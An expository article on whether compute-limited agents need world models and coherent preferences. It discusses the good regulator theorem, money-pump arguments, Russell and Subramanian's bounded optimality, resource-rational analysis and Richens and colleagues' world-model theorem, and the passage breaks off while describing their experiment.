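# Do compute-limited optimal agents need world models and coherent preferences?

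## What is proved about optimal agents, and the question a compute limit raises

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Several theorems, the oldest from the 1940s, concern agents that do this as well as possible. Theorems about knowledge show that an agent that controls its surroundings well enough must carry a model of them. Theorems about preference show that an agent that nobody can lead into a sure loss must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Most of these theorems compare the agent with the best possible behaviour and assume unlimited computation. Computers and brains have limited memory and time, so the best they can do may fall well short of that standard. It is an open question whether doing their best still requires a world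 model or coherent preferences.

### Environments, policies and regret

A robot in a row of three rooms (kitchen, hall, lab) illustrates the terms used here. It has two actions, left and right. Every move works except that the door from the hall to the lab sticks, so "right" gets the robot through with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the hall with probability 0.2. The *environment* consists of a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A *goal* is a condition on the sequence of states and actions that follows, such as "be in the lab within two moves" or "visit the kitchen, then the lab". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each history of observations. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes the goal as an input, so one robot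 can pursue many goals.

Under full observation the robot always knows which room it is in, but under partial observation it has to infer this from clues. Suppose its camera registers only wall colour, and the hall and the lab are both white. A robot that starts in the kitchen and moves right once sees white and must be in the hall. If it moves right again, it still sees white, and is now in the lab with probability 0.8 and in the hall with probability 0.2. These probabilities make up its *belief state*, the probability of each state given the history so far. Engineers have known since the 1970s that an agent can act optimally using only its belief state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that these classical results leave open whether an optimal agent has to use one.

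We also need a measure of performance. Suppose the robot is in the hall, can fully observe its surroundings, and must reach the lab within two moves. An optimal policy pushes right, and pushes again if the door sticks, so it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. A policy that pushes once and then gives up succeeds with probability 0.8. A policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the optimum as a fraction of the optimum, $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$, where $V$ is the policy's probability of success and $V^*$ is the highest probability any policy achieves. The policy that gives up after one push has regret $1 - 0.8/0.96$, or about 0.17.

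### Three senses of "has a world model"

A world model is enough information to predict what the environment will do after each action. For the robot, this is a floor plan and the number 0.8. Much of the disagreement about whether agents need a world model comes from conflating three claims about where that information is.

The weakest claim is that the model is *encoded in behaviour*. Suppose an observer offers the robot a choice between one push at the door and a lottery draw with a known chance of success. If the robot takes the door when the draw has a 75 per cent chance, and the draw when it has an 85 per cent chance, the observer can infer that the door opens between 75 and 85 per cent of the time. The observer can't infer how the robot chose, because it might be using a lookup table, with a stored answer for each situation, that someone else worked out beforehand. *General agents contain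 world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this type for agents that pursue many multi-step goals. It shows that the policy encodes a model, and explicitly leaves open whether the agent plans with it. Even optimal behaviour does not always reveal the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the extreme case in which every state produces the same observation, so the optimal policies do not depend on the transition probabilities at all.

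For an agent to hold a model *in memory*, its internal state when it acts must differ between any two histories that call for different predictions. *Aliasing* means representing two different histories with the same memory state. The robot with the colour-blind view of the hall and lab would alias if it forgot whether it had moved right once or twice. Both histories end in white, but the probability that the robot is in the lab is 0 after one move and 0.8 after two. Nayebi's theorems for partial observation are about memory in this sense.

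A program can also *use a model for planning*. It runs the model forward for several candidate actions, compares the predicted results and picks the best action. This is probably what most people mean by an agent with a world model. It takes the most computation of the three, because the program repeats the work at every decision. None of the theorems below proves that optimal agents plan this way.

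### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the oldest well-known attempt to prove that control requires modelling. In its setting, a system takes a random state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together fix an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$. The regulator may randomise, so a distribution $p(R \mid S)$ describes it. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z) = -\sum p(z)\log p(z)$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts by a mapping $h$ from $S$ to $R$, giving exactly one response to each state of the system.

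The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, randomizes between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards the action whose outcome is already more likely overall makes the distribution of outcomes more lopsided. This lowers its entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore randomizes only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and it could always choose one of them without changing the entropy. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely system states and a regulator that tosses a coin in one of them. In that state, the coin toss leads to a different outcome half the time, so one outcome has probability 5/6 and another 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the right action in that state instead,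 the entropy is zero.

The proof establishes that the regulator is deterministic, and Conant and Ashby call it a model because its actions are then the system's states "as seen through a mapping". But that mapping can carry no information about the system. Suppose the robot has to keep the lab door shut while people in the corridor push at it, and the door has a bolt that the robot can slide. Bolting the door keeps it shut whoever pushes, so the outcome never varies and its entropy is zero. The policy of always bolting the door maps every state of the corridor to the same action, so it satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the corridor. For this reason, Richens and colleagues do not count the theorem as evidence that agents have models. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the same objection to the good regulator theorem and to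 a related result in control theory, the internal model principle, arguing that both define "internal model" so loosely that systems which use none still qualify. Conant and Ashby conceded part of this themselves, noting that other regulators could be just as successful without being models, but they set those aside as unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) writes that the original paper has what "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper, and tries to prove something closer to the title. He replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility and drops the assumption that the regulator sees the system's state directly. His main change is that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator sees some data $X$, stores a summary $M$ of it, and loses access to $X$. It later receives further data $Y$, which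 determine which decision problem (Wentworth calls it a game) it faces, and then acts on $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose that in the morning the robot sees one of two clues about whether a parcel is in the lab or the kitchen. The parcel is in the lab with probability 0.7 if the clue is muddy footprints, and 0.6 if it is an open window. In the afternoon the robot receives an order and may search one room. If the order gives one point for finding the parcel in either room, the robot should search the lab after either clue, so it loses nothing by forgetting which clue it saw. Now suppose the order gives one point for finding the parcel in the lab and two for finding it in the kitchen. After the footprints, searching the lab earns 0.7 points on average and searching the kitchen earns 0.6, so the robot should search the lab. After the open window, the averages are 0.6 and 0.8, so it should search the kitchen.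 If the robot might receive this second order, it has to remember which clue it saw.

Wentworth's theorem generalises this. A set of games is rich enough if, for any two different distributions over the system's state that the first round of data could support, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. With such a set, an optimal regulator must store different values for data that support different distributions. If it also stores as little as possible, it stores the same value whenever the data support the same distribution. Its memory must therefore match the Bayesian posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the distribution over system states given the data, up to a relabelling.

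This is an improvement because the bolt-shooting robot no longer passes. A constant memory fails as soon as some game depends on information it discarded. The conclusion is only about the model held in memory, so a regulator that looked up its move in a table indexed by $M$ and $Y$, without planning, would satisfy it. The theorem also counts the bits the regulator stores, but not the computation needed to calculate the posterior from raw data or the best move from the posterior.

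Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, aim for generality instead. They start from Artificial Life, a field that builds simple simulated creatures and robots, many of which do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Their theorem covers any deterministic agent that, from suitable starting conditions, keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states. An observer can always interpret such an agent's internal states as beliefs about which environment states are possible, updated with each sensor reading. The beliefs are part of the observer's description and may be trivial, which is how creatures without apparent models fit the theorem. If every successful regulator has a model in this sense, we learn little about how a compute-limited agent works from finding that it has one too.

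### Coherent preferences and the money pump

An agent has *coherent preferences* if a single utility function explains all its choices as expected-utility maximisation. The usual argument that a rational agent must have coherent preferences is that incoherence costs money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of an academic who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). An associate professorship would pay $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each gives more prestige for slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is large. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and asks for a $20 bribe each time. The academic accepts each swap as an improvement and ends with the original contract and $60 less.

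An academic who knows the whole sequence can avoid this pump by reasoning backwards. At the third swap the academic would pay to go from B to A, so accepting the second swap means ending up with A minus the bribes. The academic prefers C to that, and so takes C and stops. Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers so that the payment comes first. The academic starts with A and can pay now to keep it for good. If the academic refuses, the next offer is B, and refusing B leaves a choice between C and A. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that the last choice would be C, that B is better than C, and that A at a small price is better than B. The academic therefore pays to keep A, although refusing both offers and then choosing A would have been free. This pump works on an agent that reasons through the whole decision tree, which a compute-limited agent may be unable to do.

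Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function exists whose expected value reproduces the agent's rankings. The agent must be able to rank every pair of lotteries, and its rankings must be transitive, continuous and unaffected by mixing the same third lottery into both lotteries being compared. Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate any of these conditions except continuity, for which he has only something close to a money pump.

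The theorem describes an agent's choices and does not require the agent to store a utility function or calculate an expectation. Choices that fit this description well also do not imply that the agent knows anything. Richens and colleagues observe that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

### Where free computation enters

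*Selection theorems* are theorems that let us infer an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. The idea is that evolution, neural network training and market competition favour agents that do well, so we should expect the agents we find to have whatever structure good performance requires. Wentworth's repair is one example, where the structure is memory. Money-pump arguments can be another if the selecting process weeds out agents that waste resources. Such arguments combine a mathematical claim that agents lacking some feature do worse with an empirical claim that the selecting process can find the agents that do better.

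Computation drops out of sight in the first part. The condition that Richens and colleagues place on an agent is that for every goal in a large set

$$P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \pi').$$

The maximum on the right runs over all policies $\pi'$, where a policy is any function from histories and goals to actions. The definition doesn't require that a program could evaluate that function in a year, or that its description would fit in any memory. For the robot that sees only whether a wall is white, there are up to $4^{20}$ histories of twenty moves, about 1.1 trillion, and the maximum includes policies that assign each one its own arbitrary action. Richens and colleagues call an agent that meets this condition "bounded", but the condition limits only its failure rate and the length of the goals, not its compute.

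For coherence, the assumption of unlimited compute is part of the first von Neumann–Morgenstern condition, completeness. This condition requires an agent to rank every pair of lotteries, however complex they are and however long it would take to work out their value.

There are therefore two standards of optimality. The *unbounded optimum* is the best of all policies, with no limit on computation. The *bounded optimum* is the policy produced by the best program that a given machine can run within its limits. In a large building with elaborate errands, the unbounded optimum might succeed 90 per cent of the time and the best program for the robot's own processor 60 per cent. That program has a regret of one third relative to the unbounded optimum, but its *regret within the class* is zero because nothing the robot could run would do better. A theorem that assumes low regret applies to this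 program only if one third counts as low. If it doesn't, the theorem isn't refuted, but it doesn't cover the best agent anyone could build with that hardware.

One view is that the bounded optimum will often be a bundle of heuristics (simple rules that ignore part of the available information) and stored answers. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent that keeps sensing and reacting does not need an internal copy. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that a room thermostat senses the temperature it controls but has no information about the weather, the walls or the people in the room, and that even precision temperature controllers work by tuned feedback alone. Another commenter answered that such controllers are not in general optimal. Someone who holds the heuristics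 view can accept this, because a bounded optimum only has to do as well as anything else the same hardware could run. Learning an accurate model is hard and running it takes time at every decision, so on a fixed compute budget, a model leaves less for other computation.

The opposing view is that agents need models because their resources are limited. With unlimited storage, the robot could act optimally from a table with a separate answer for every history and every errand, and would never need to know that the door opens four times in five. A small memory can't hold that table, but it can hold the floor plan and that one probability, from which the robot can work out all the answers. Wentworth's theorem directly supports this view, since the pressure to store little, combined with uncertainty about the coming task, forces the memory to match the posterior. Similarly, an agent that stores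 a compact statement of its goal, and derives its behaviour from that as situations arise, needs no separate rule for each situation.

An agent can have a world model without coherent preferences, or the reverse, though both views tend to treat them together. The academic in the dean's office can have a flawless model of the dean, predict every offer, and still pay and get nothing in return, because the academic's preferences form a cycle. The robot that always bolts the door has no model of the corridor, yet a utility of one for a shut door and zero for an open one explains everything it does. A limit on computation could remove the need for either a world model or coherent preferences without removing the need for the other.

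## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995) defined bounded optimality exactly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They thought artificial intelligence had been aiming at standards that no machine could meet. One was *perfect rationality*, which means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given the observations so far. No physical agent can do this outside trivial environments, because choosing takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Another was *calculative rationality*, which means eventually producing the action that would have been best when the thinking began. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long to move.

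### From the best policy to the best program

Russell and Subramanian's definition depends on separating a policy from the program that produces it. At each time step, a machine $M$ running a program $l$ takes the latest observation and the program's internal state, carries out a limited number of instructions, and outputs an action and a new internal state. If the program hasn't finished computing, the action may be to do nothing. A slow program and a fast one therefore produce different policies even if they would eventually reach the same answers.

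Every program on $M$ produces some policy, but no program on $M$ produces most policies. Russell and Subramanian call a policy *feasible* for $M$ if some program produces it. This is a much stronger condition than being computable, because a program can compute a function by giving the right answer eventually, whereas a feasible policy needs the answer on time. The two standards of optimality are then

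$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability, and $V$ is the expected utility across them. On the left, $f$ ranges over all policies and the machine does not appear, so $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the unbounded optimum. On the right, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs $l$. The program $l_{\text{opt}}$ produces the bounded optimum.

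Suppose the environment is tournament chess and $M$ is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. A program that searches to the end of the game loses on time, so its policy is far from $f_{\text{opt}}$. The memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of these has the best expected score against the given opponents. Nobody knows which one it is, but we know that it exists and that the computer can run it, which we don't know about a program that plays perfectly.

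### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the bounded optimum for a machine that sorts letters. The machine scans each letter's postcode and must send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition procedures, which in their simulation are neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a run time $t$ and a quality $q$, the expected reward from following its recommendation (here, the probability of picking the right bin). A program is a list of procedures, which the machine runs in order on the same image. When time runs out, it follows the recommendation of the completed procedure with the highest $q$.

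The best list depends on the kind of time pressure. If the machine knows the deadline exactly, it should run only the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, it should run only the procedure with the highest $q - ct$. A list of several procedures becomes useful when the deadline is random and the machine receives a signal when it arrives, as when letters come at irregular intervals and a sensor detects the next one.

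Three procedures in their paper have qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Suppose the next letter arrives after either 3 or 10 seconds, with equal probability. The slowest procedure alone finishes before the letter arrives only half the time, so it is worth $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$, and each of the other two alone is worth less. If the machine runs the fastest procedure and then the slowest, it has a rough answer after 2 seconds and a good one after 9. Running both in this order is worth $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.45$.

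To find the best list in general, Russell and Subramanian first show that some optimal list runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. They then build it up by dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. Let $S(i,t)$ be the highest value of any list that ends with procedure $i$ finishing at time $t$, and let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has arrived by then. With the procedures numbered from worst to best,

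$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\,\bigl[\,S(k,\,t-t_i) + (q_i-q_k)(1-P_d(t))\,\bigr].$$

Adding procedure $i$ after procedure $k$ improves the answer by $q_i - q_k$, but only if the deadline comes after $t$. Here $k = 0$ means that nothing has run yet. In the example, the fastest procedure contributes 0.2 and the slowest adds $0.5 \times 0.5$, for the same total of 0.45. For $n$ procedures with a total run time of $L$, the calculation takes on the order of $n^2L$ steps. The number of steps needed to check every ordered list would double with each extra procedure.

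In the simulation the sorter could reject a letter immediately or use any of 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds and higher accuracy for longer run times. Both the optimal list and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute, where the list did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

The resulting agent contains a default action and a few networks in a fixed order. It resets after each letter, so it keeps no information about earlier ones. The designer used the distribution of arrival times to choose this sequence, but the agent stores no copy of that distribution and does not predict the effects of its actions. It is proven to be bounded optimal, although it holds no world model in memory and does no planning.

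However, this is weak evidence that bounded optima generally lack models. Sorting one letter has no effect on the next, so the machine would gain nothing by predicting the consequences of its choices. The proof also compares only lists made from a given set of procedures and treats each procedure as a black box. It does not show that the best list outperforms every other program the chip could run.

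### Ignoring constant factors

Under the strict definition, which program is best can depend on hardware details that have little to do with good design. For example, replacing a multiplication with a faster instruction could change the answer. Computer scientists avoid the same problem when comparing algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They regard a sorting method that takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps as a real advance over one that takes $n^2$, but not a method that only saves one instruction per step.

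Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. Let $n$ measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V_{\min}(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

$$V_{\min}(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V_{\min}(l', M, n) \quad\text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0,$$

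where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster, or given $k$ times as much memory. So the program needs only a fixed improvement in hardware to match any rival in the worst case, however complex the environment becomes. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves when to stop thinking, and delay costs them utility.

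With this slack, one program can serve for every deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, runs the fastest procedure twice, and then runs the slowest. On a machine four times faster, it has the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, an optimal list on the original machine has the 0.2 answer after 2 seconds and the 0.5 answer after 7, so the general-purpose program is never behind. A factor of four is enough because rounding a deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time, and the earlier attempts together take less time than the final one, so including them at most doubles the time again.

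The relaxed definition affects the question of world models in two ways. A planner that takes three times as long as a heuristic to reach the same decisions counts as equally good, so small savings in time no longer favour either. But a constant factor can't offset a difference that keeps growing. If a lookup table doubles in size with every room added to a building, while a compact program does the same job in memory proportional to the number of rooms, the table will eventually need more than any fixed multiple of the program's memory.

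### Deciding how long to decide

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that expected-utility theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The theory requires this because the digit follows from things the person already knows. The obvious repair is to maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating, which I. J. Good, another statistician, called *type II rationality*.

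This repair seems to lead to an infinite regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking takes effort, so besides choosing an amount, a person has to choose how to think about the amount. Choosing a way of thinking also takes thought, which adds another choice, and so on without end. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, argues that it is inconsistent to say people choose imperfect actions because finding better ones takes effort, and then assume that they choose their methods of thinking perfectly.

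Russell and Subramanian trace the problem to Good's proposal, as they read it, that an agent should find the best deliberation for each decision separately. For a chess program, this means finding the best set of positions to examine before every move, which can be harder than choosing the move. They compare whole programs instead. One program may spend ten milliseconds estimating whether further computation is worthwhile. The clock keeps running during the estimate, so any loss from the delay is included in the program's score. Another program may skip the estimate and always compute for one second. They prefer whichever program does better over all the situations the agent will meet. The machine itself doesn't make this comparison, so it doesn't also have to decide how to decide.

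Whatever produces the agent, such as an engineer, a training process or evolution, has to find the best program, rather than the agent itself. A designer can find the mail sorter's program in advance with the dynamic programming method, but nobody can find the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Any selection argument about limited agents therefore depends on how close the process that produces them can get to the best program.

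Lipman asks instead what an agent would choose given its own uncertain view of its options. He adds ways of refining that view as further options, then ways of choosing among those, and continues beyond every finite level. He proves that the process reaches a fixed point, where the options already include every way of refining the agent's view of them. At that point he can consistently assume that the agent takes the option it sees as best. Thorstad objects that the further such a hierarchy extends, the less it resembles any problem a limited agent faces. The objection doesn't apply to bounded optimality, which ranks programs from outside the agent and makes no claim about how the choice looks to the agent.

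### From satisficing to resource-rational analysis

The economist Herbert Simon had raised the underlying problem in the 1950s. He proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they stop searching once they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel wants a room under \$150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. A satisficer takes the first room that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but they may reject an excellent \$100 room six miles away and then pay almost \$150 for a mediocre one.

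Russell and Subramanian note that Simon's approach made it possible to calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but kept the agent's design fixed. Under bounded optimality, the design can vary too. Satisficing is then one kind of program among many, and whether it is the best one depends on the machine and the environment.

Psychologists later applied the idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, replace the machine with a brain and the set of programs with the set of minds that are biologically feasible for it. The best of these minds would achieve the highest expected utility over a lifetime. Optimising over a whole lifetime is impractical, so they divide it into episodes and look for the best heuristic for each:

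$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}].$$

$H_B$ is the set of heuristics that brain $B$ can execute, and $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the resulting decision or belief. The cost is the utility that the same time and mental resources would have produced if used elsewhere. The definition of $l_{\text{opt}}$ instead uses limits to restrict the set of programs and does not subtract a separate cost for thinking.

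A resource-rational analysis begins with a problem that part of the mind has to solve. The researcher proposes a set of basic mental operations and the time and other resources each one uses, derives the algorithm that best balances performance against resource use, and compares its predictions with people's behaviour. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the problem or the assumed operations and repeats the process. A good fit obtained by adjusting the assumed limits is weaker evidence about the mind than one obtained with limits that were measured independently.

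Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already solved most of this optimisation problem, so a person usually just applies the resulting rule rather than working it out in their head. Because these processes have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They present the framework as a method for generating precise hypotheses about the mind and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

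The most recent general statement of this programme is a book by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026), *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. Other work has made particular limits more explicit. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) adds a general model of bounded memory to *computational rationality*, a closely related approach that explains apparently irrational behaviour as the result of running rational methods on limited resources.

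### Memory, time and description length

"Limited computation" can mean a limit on program length, running time or working memory, and a program that uses little of one may use a lot of another. Savage's digit of π illustrates this. A program of a few hundred characters can compute any digit, but a remote digit takes a long time and a lot of working memory. Looking up a digit in a table of the first million is almost immediate and needs hardly any working memory, but the table takes about 3.3 million bits to store.

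A limit on *time per decision* restricts how many steps a program can take before it has to act, as in the mail sorter. A limit on *memory* restricts how much changing information the program can hold while it runs. Russell and Subramanian cite a result in game theory where limiting memory makes cooperation stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If unbounded players play a known number of rounds, always defecting is the only equilibrium. If each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

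A limit on *description length* restricts the number of bits needed to write down the program, including any data stored with it. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes description length from the work a program does when it runs, and points out that producing the same output with less work can require a much longer description. For example, a chess engine can look up positions in a stored table of solved endgames instead of searching, but the table must first be built, which takes much more work than looking up a position. Sunehag therefore treats the work of acquiring a capability separately from the work of using it.

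Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people as inferring a short program that generates a sequence they see. Its "memory" constraint is the description length of the inferred program, and its "computational" constraint is a limit on the search for that program, so neither is a limit on working memory.

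Machine learning often also limits the set of functions a learner can represent. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, liken the best predictor within such a set to a bounded optimum, but note that the restriction is on expressive power, not computational resources. Making a standard neural network smaller reduces the number of parameters to store, the computation in each pass and the range of functions it can represent, so if a small network contains a compact model, it can be hard to tell which limit was responsible.

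### What the definition leaves open

The definition of $l_{\text{opt}}$ does not specify what the program contains. Russell and SubramanianChose this deliberately, so that the definition would also cover agents that act well without reasoning or planning, which researchers such as Brooks held were possible. They also treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it.

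The best program's contents depend on the machine, its limits and the tasks it faces. Suppose a delivery robot has to take the shortest route to any destination it is given in a building of 1,000 rooms, with about four doors each, all of which open reliably. A table that gives the right door for every combination of current room and destination needs about a million entries. A floor plan that lists where each door leads needs only about 4,000. However, the robot then has to search the plan for a route, which may mean examining every entry.

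If the robot can store a million entries but can examine only ten between moves, the table is a bounded optimum because it produces perfect routes, and no program that searches the whole floor plan before each move could keep up. If the robot can store 10,000 entries and examine 10,000 between moves, the full table doesn't fit, but the robot can store the floor plan and search it before each move, which produces the same perfect routes. A robot that can store 10,000 entries and examine only ten can use neither method. It might do best with a rule such as taking the door that points most nearly towards the destination, even though this sometimes leads to a dead end.

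The best program can also depend on the errands. If every delivery goes to one of five rooms, a table for those destinations needs only 5,000 entries, so even the third robot can store it and take perfect routes without planning. If a robot has enough storage for the full table and enough time for the search, the table program and the search program are both bounded optima, and they produce the same behaviour although only the search program plans.

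## When the world-model theorems still apply to a limited agent

A program that plans its routes and a program that looks them up can behave identically, so a theorem about behaviour can't show which one an agent uses. It can still show how much information about the environment the behaviour carries. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem by describing how an observer could measure an environment just by setting goals for an agent and watching its choices. The measurement works if the agent does well enough on those goals, but a limited agent may not.

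### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the transition probabilities stay fixed and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a list of such sequences, and completing any one sequence on the list achieves the goal. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

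Suppose an observer wants to know how often the door between the hall and the lab opens for the robot, but can only set goals and watch the robot's first move. The observer tells the robot to push at the door ten times, going back to the hall after each success. The robot achieves the goal if it moves left first and the door then opens at most $k$ times, or if it moves right first and the door then opens more than $k$ times. The first move commits the robot to one of these outcomes, and after that it makes its ten attempts with nothing left to decide.

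If $k$ is 7, the door opens more than seven times with probability 0.68 and at most seven times with probability 0.32, so an optimal robot moves right. If $k$ is 8, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, so the robot moves left. As the observer raises $k$ from 0 to 10, the robot's first move changes only once, at 8, the median number of openings. Dividing 8 by the ten attempts gives 0.8, the probability that the door opens on each attempt.

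An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly different point. With a regret of at most 0.5, it can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It can therefore move right when $k$ is 8, because 0.38 is about 60 per cent of 0.62, but it must still move right at 7 and left at 9. The observer sees the switch at 8 or 9 and estimates 0.8 or 0.9.

In general, let $P$ be the true probability, $N$ the number of attempts, $X$ the number of successes and $k^*$ the switch point. A regret of at most $\delta$ implies that $P(X \le k^*)$ and $P(X \ge k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. This is one half for a perfect agent, which puts $k^*$ at the median, and it shrinks as $\delta$ grows. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then puts $k^*$ within $\sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of the expected number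 of successes, $NP$. Each attempt takes two sub-goals (push in the hall, then get the required result) and the first move takes one more, so a goal with $N$ attempts has depth $n = 2N+1$. Dividing the distance by $N$ gives the theorem's bound on the error of the estimate $\hat P = k^*/N$:

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a door that opens half the time and a goal of depth 101, which means 50 attempts, the error bound is about 0.07 if the agent's regret is at most 0.1. If its regret may be as high as 0.9, the bound rises only to 0.22, and nine times as many attempts would bring it back to 0.07. An agent with that much regret can fail 90% of the time even on goals that the best policy nearly always achieves. As long as the regret stays below 1 on every test goal, the observer can make the estimate as accurate as they like by using deep enough goals.

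Rare events are an exception at any fixed depth. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the error bound at depth 101 and a regret of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the door opening. So the agent can treat the door as permanently shut and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with some regret or a limited horizon need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

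### Short horizons and single goals

Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a *myopic* agent, whose every goal is to reach some set of states in the next step, may reveal nothing about how likely its actions are to succeed. To act optimally, such an agent has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not what that chance is. The robot in the hall should move right to reach the lab whether the door opens 80 per cent of the time or 5 per cent, because moving left never gets it there.

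The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer who knows only the policy can't rule out any probability between 0 and 1 for a given transition. The mail sorter's situation was similar, since its choice of bin affected only the letter in front of it.

A long horizon isn't enough either if the agent has only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) derives how much an observer learns about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function, which gives a fixed number of points for being in each state. It assumes that the observer initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities and that the policy depends only on the current state. With $n$ states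 and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ such policies. Swapping the effects of two actions in an environment also swaps which policy is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$, which gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

Specifying a deterministic policy for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes about 46 bits. The environment's transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities, so even the optimal policy of an agent with unlimited compute reveals very little about it. An agent with one task carries little information about its environment because the task requires little, and limiting the agent's computation can only reduce that information further.

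### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the measurement on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The test goals were simpler than those in the proof: the agent had to choose between a run of successes on some transition and a run of failures on it, and the observer varied the lengths of the runs.

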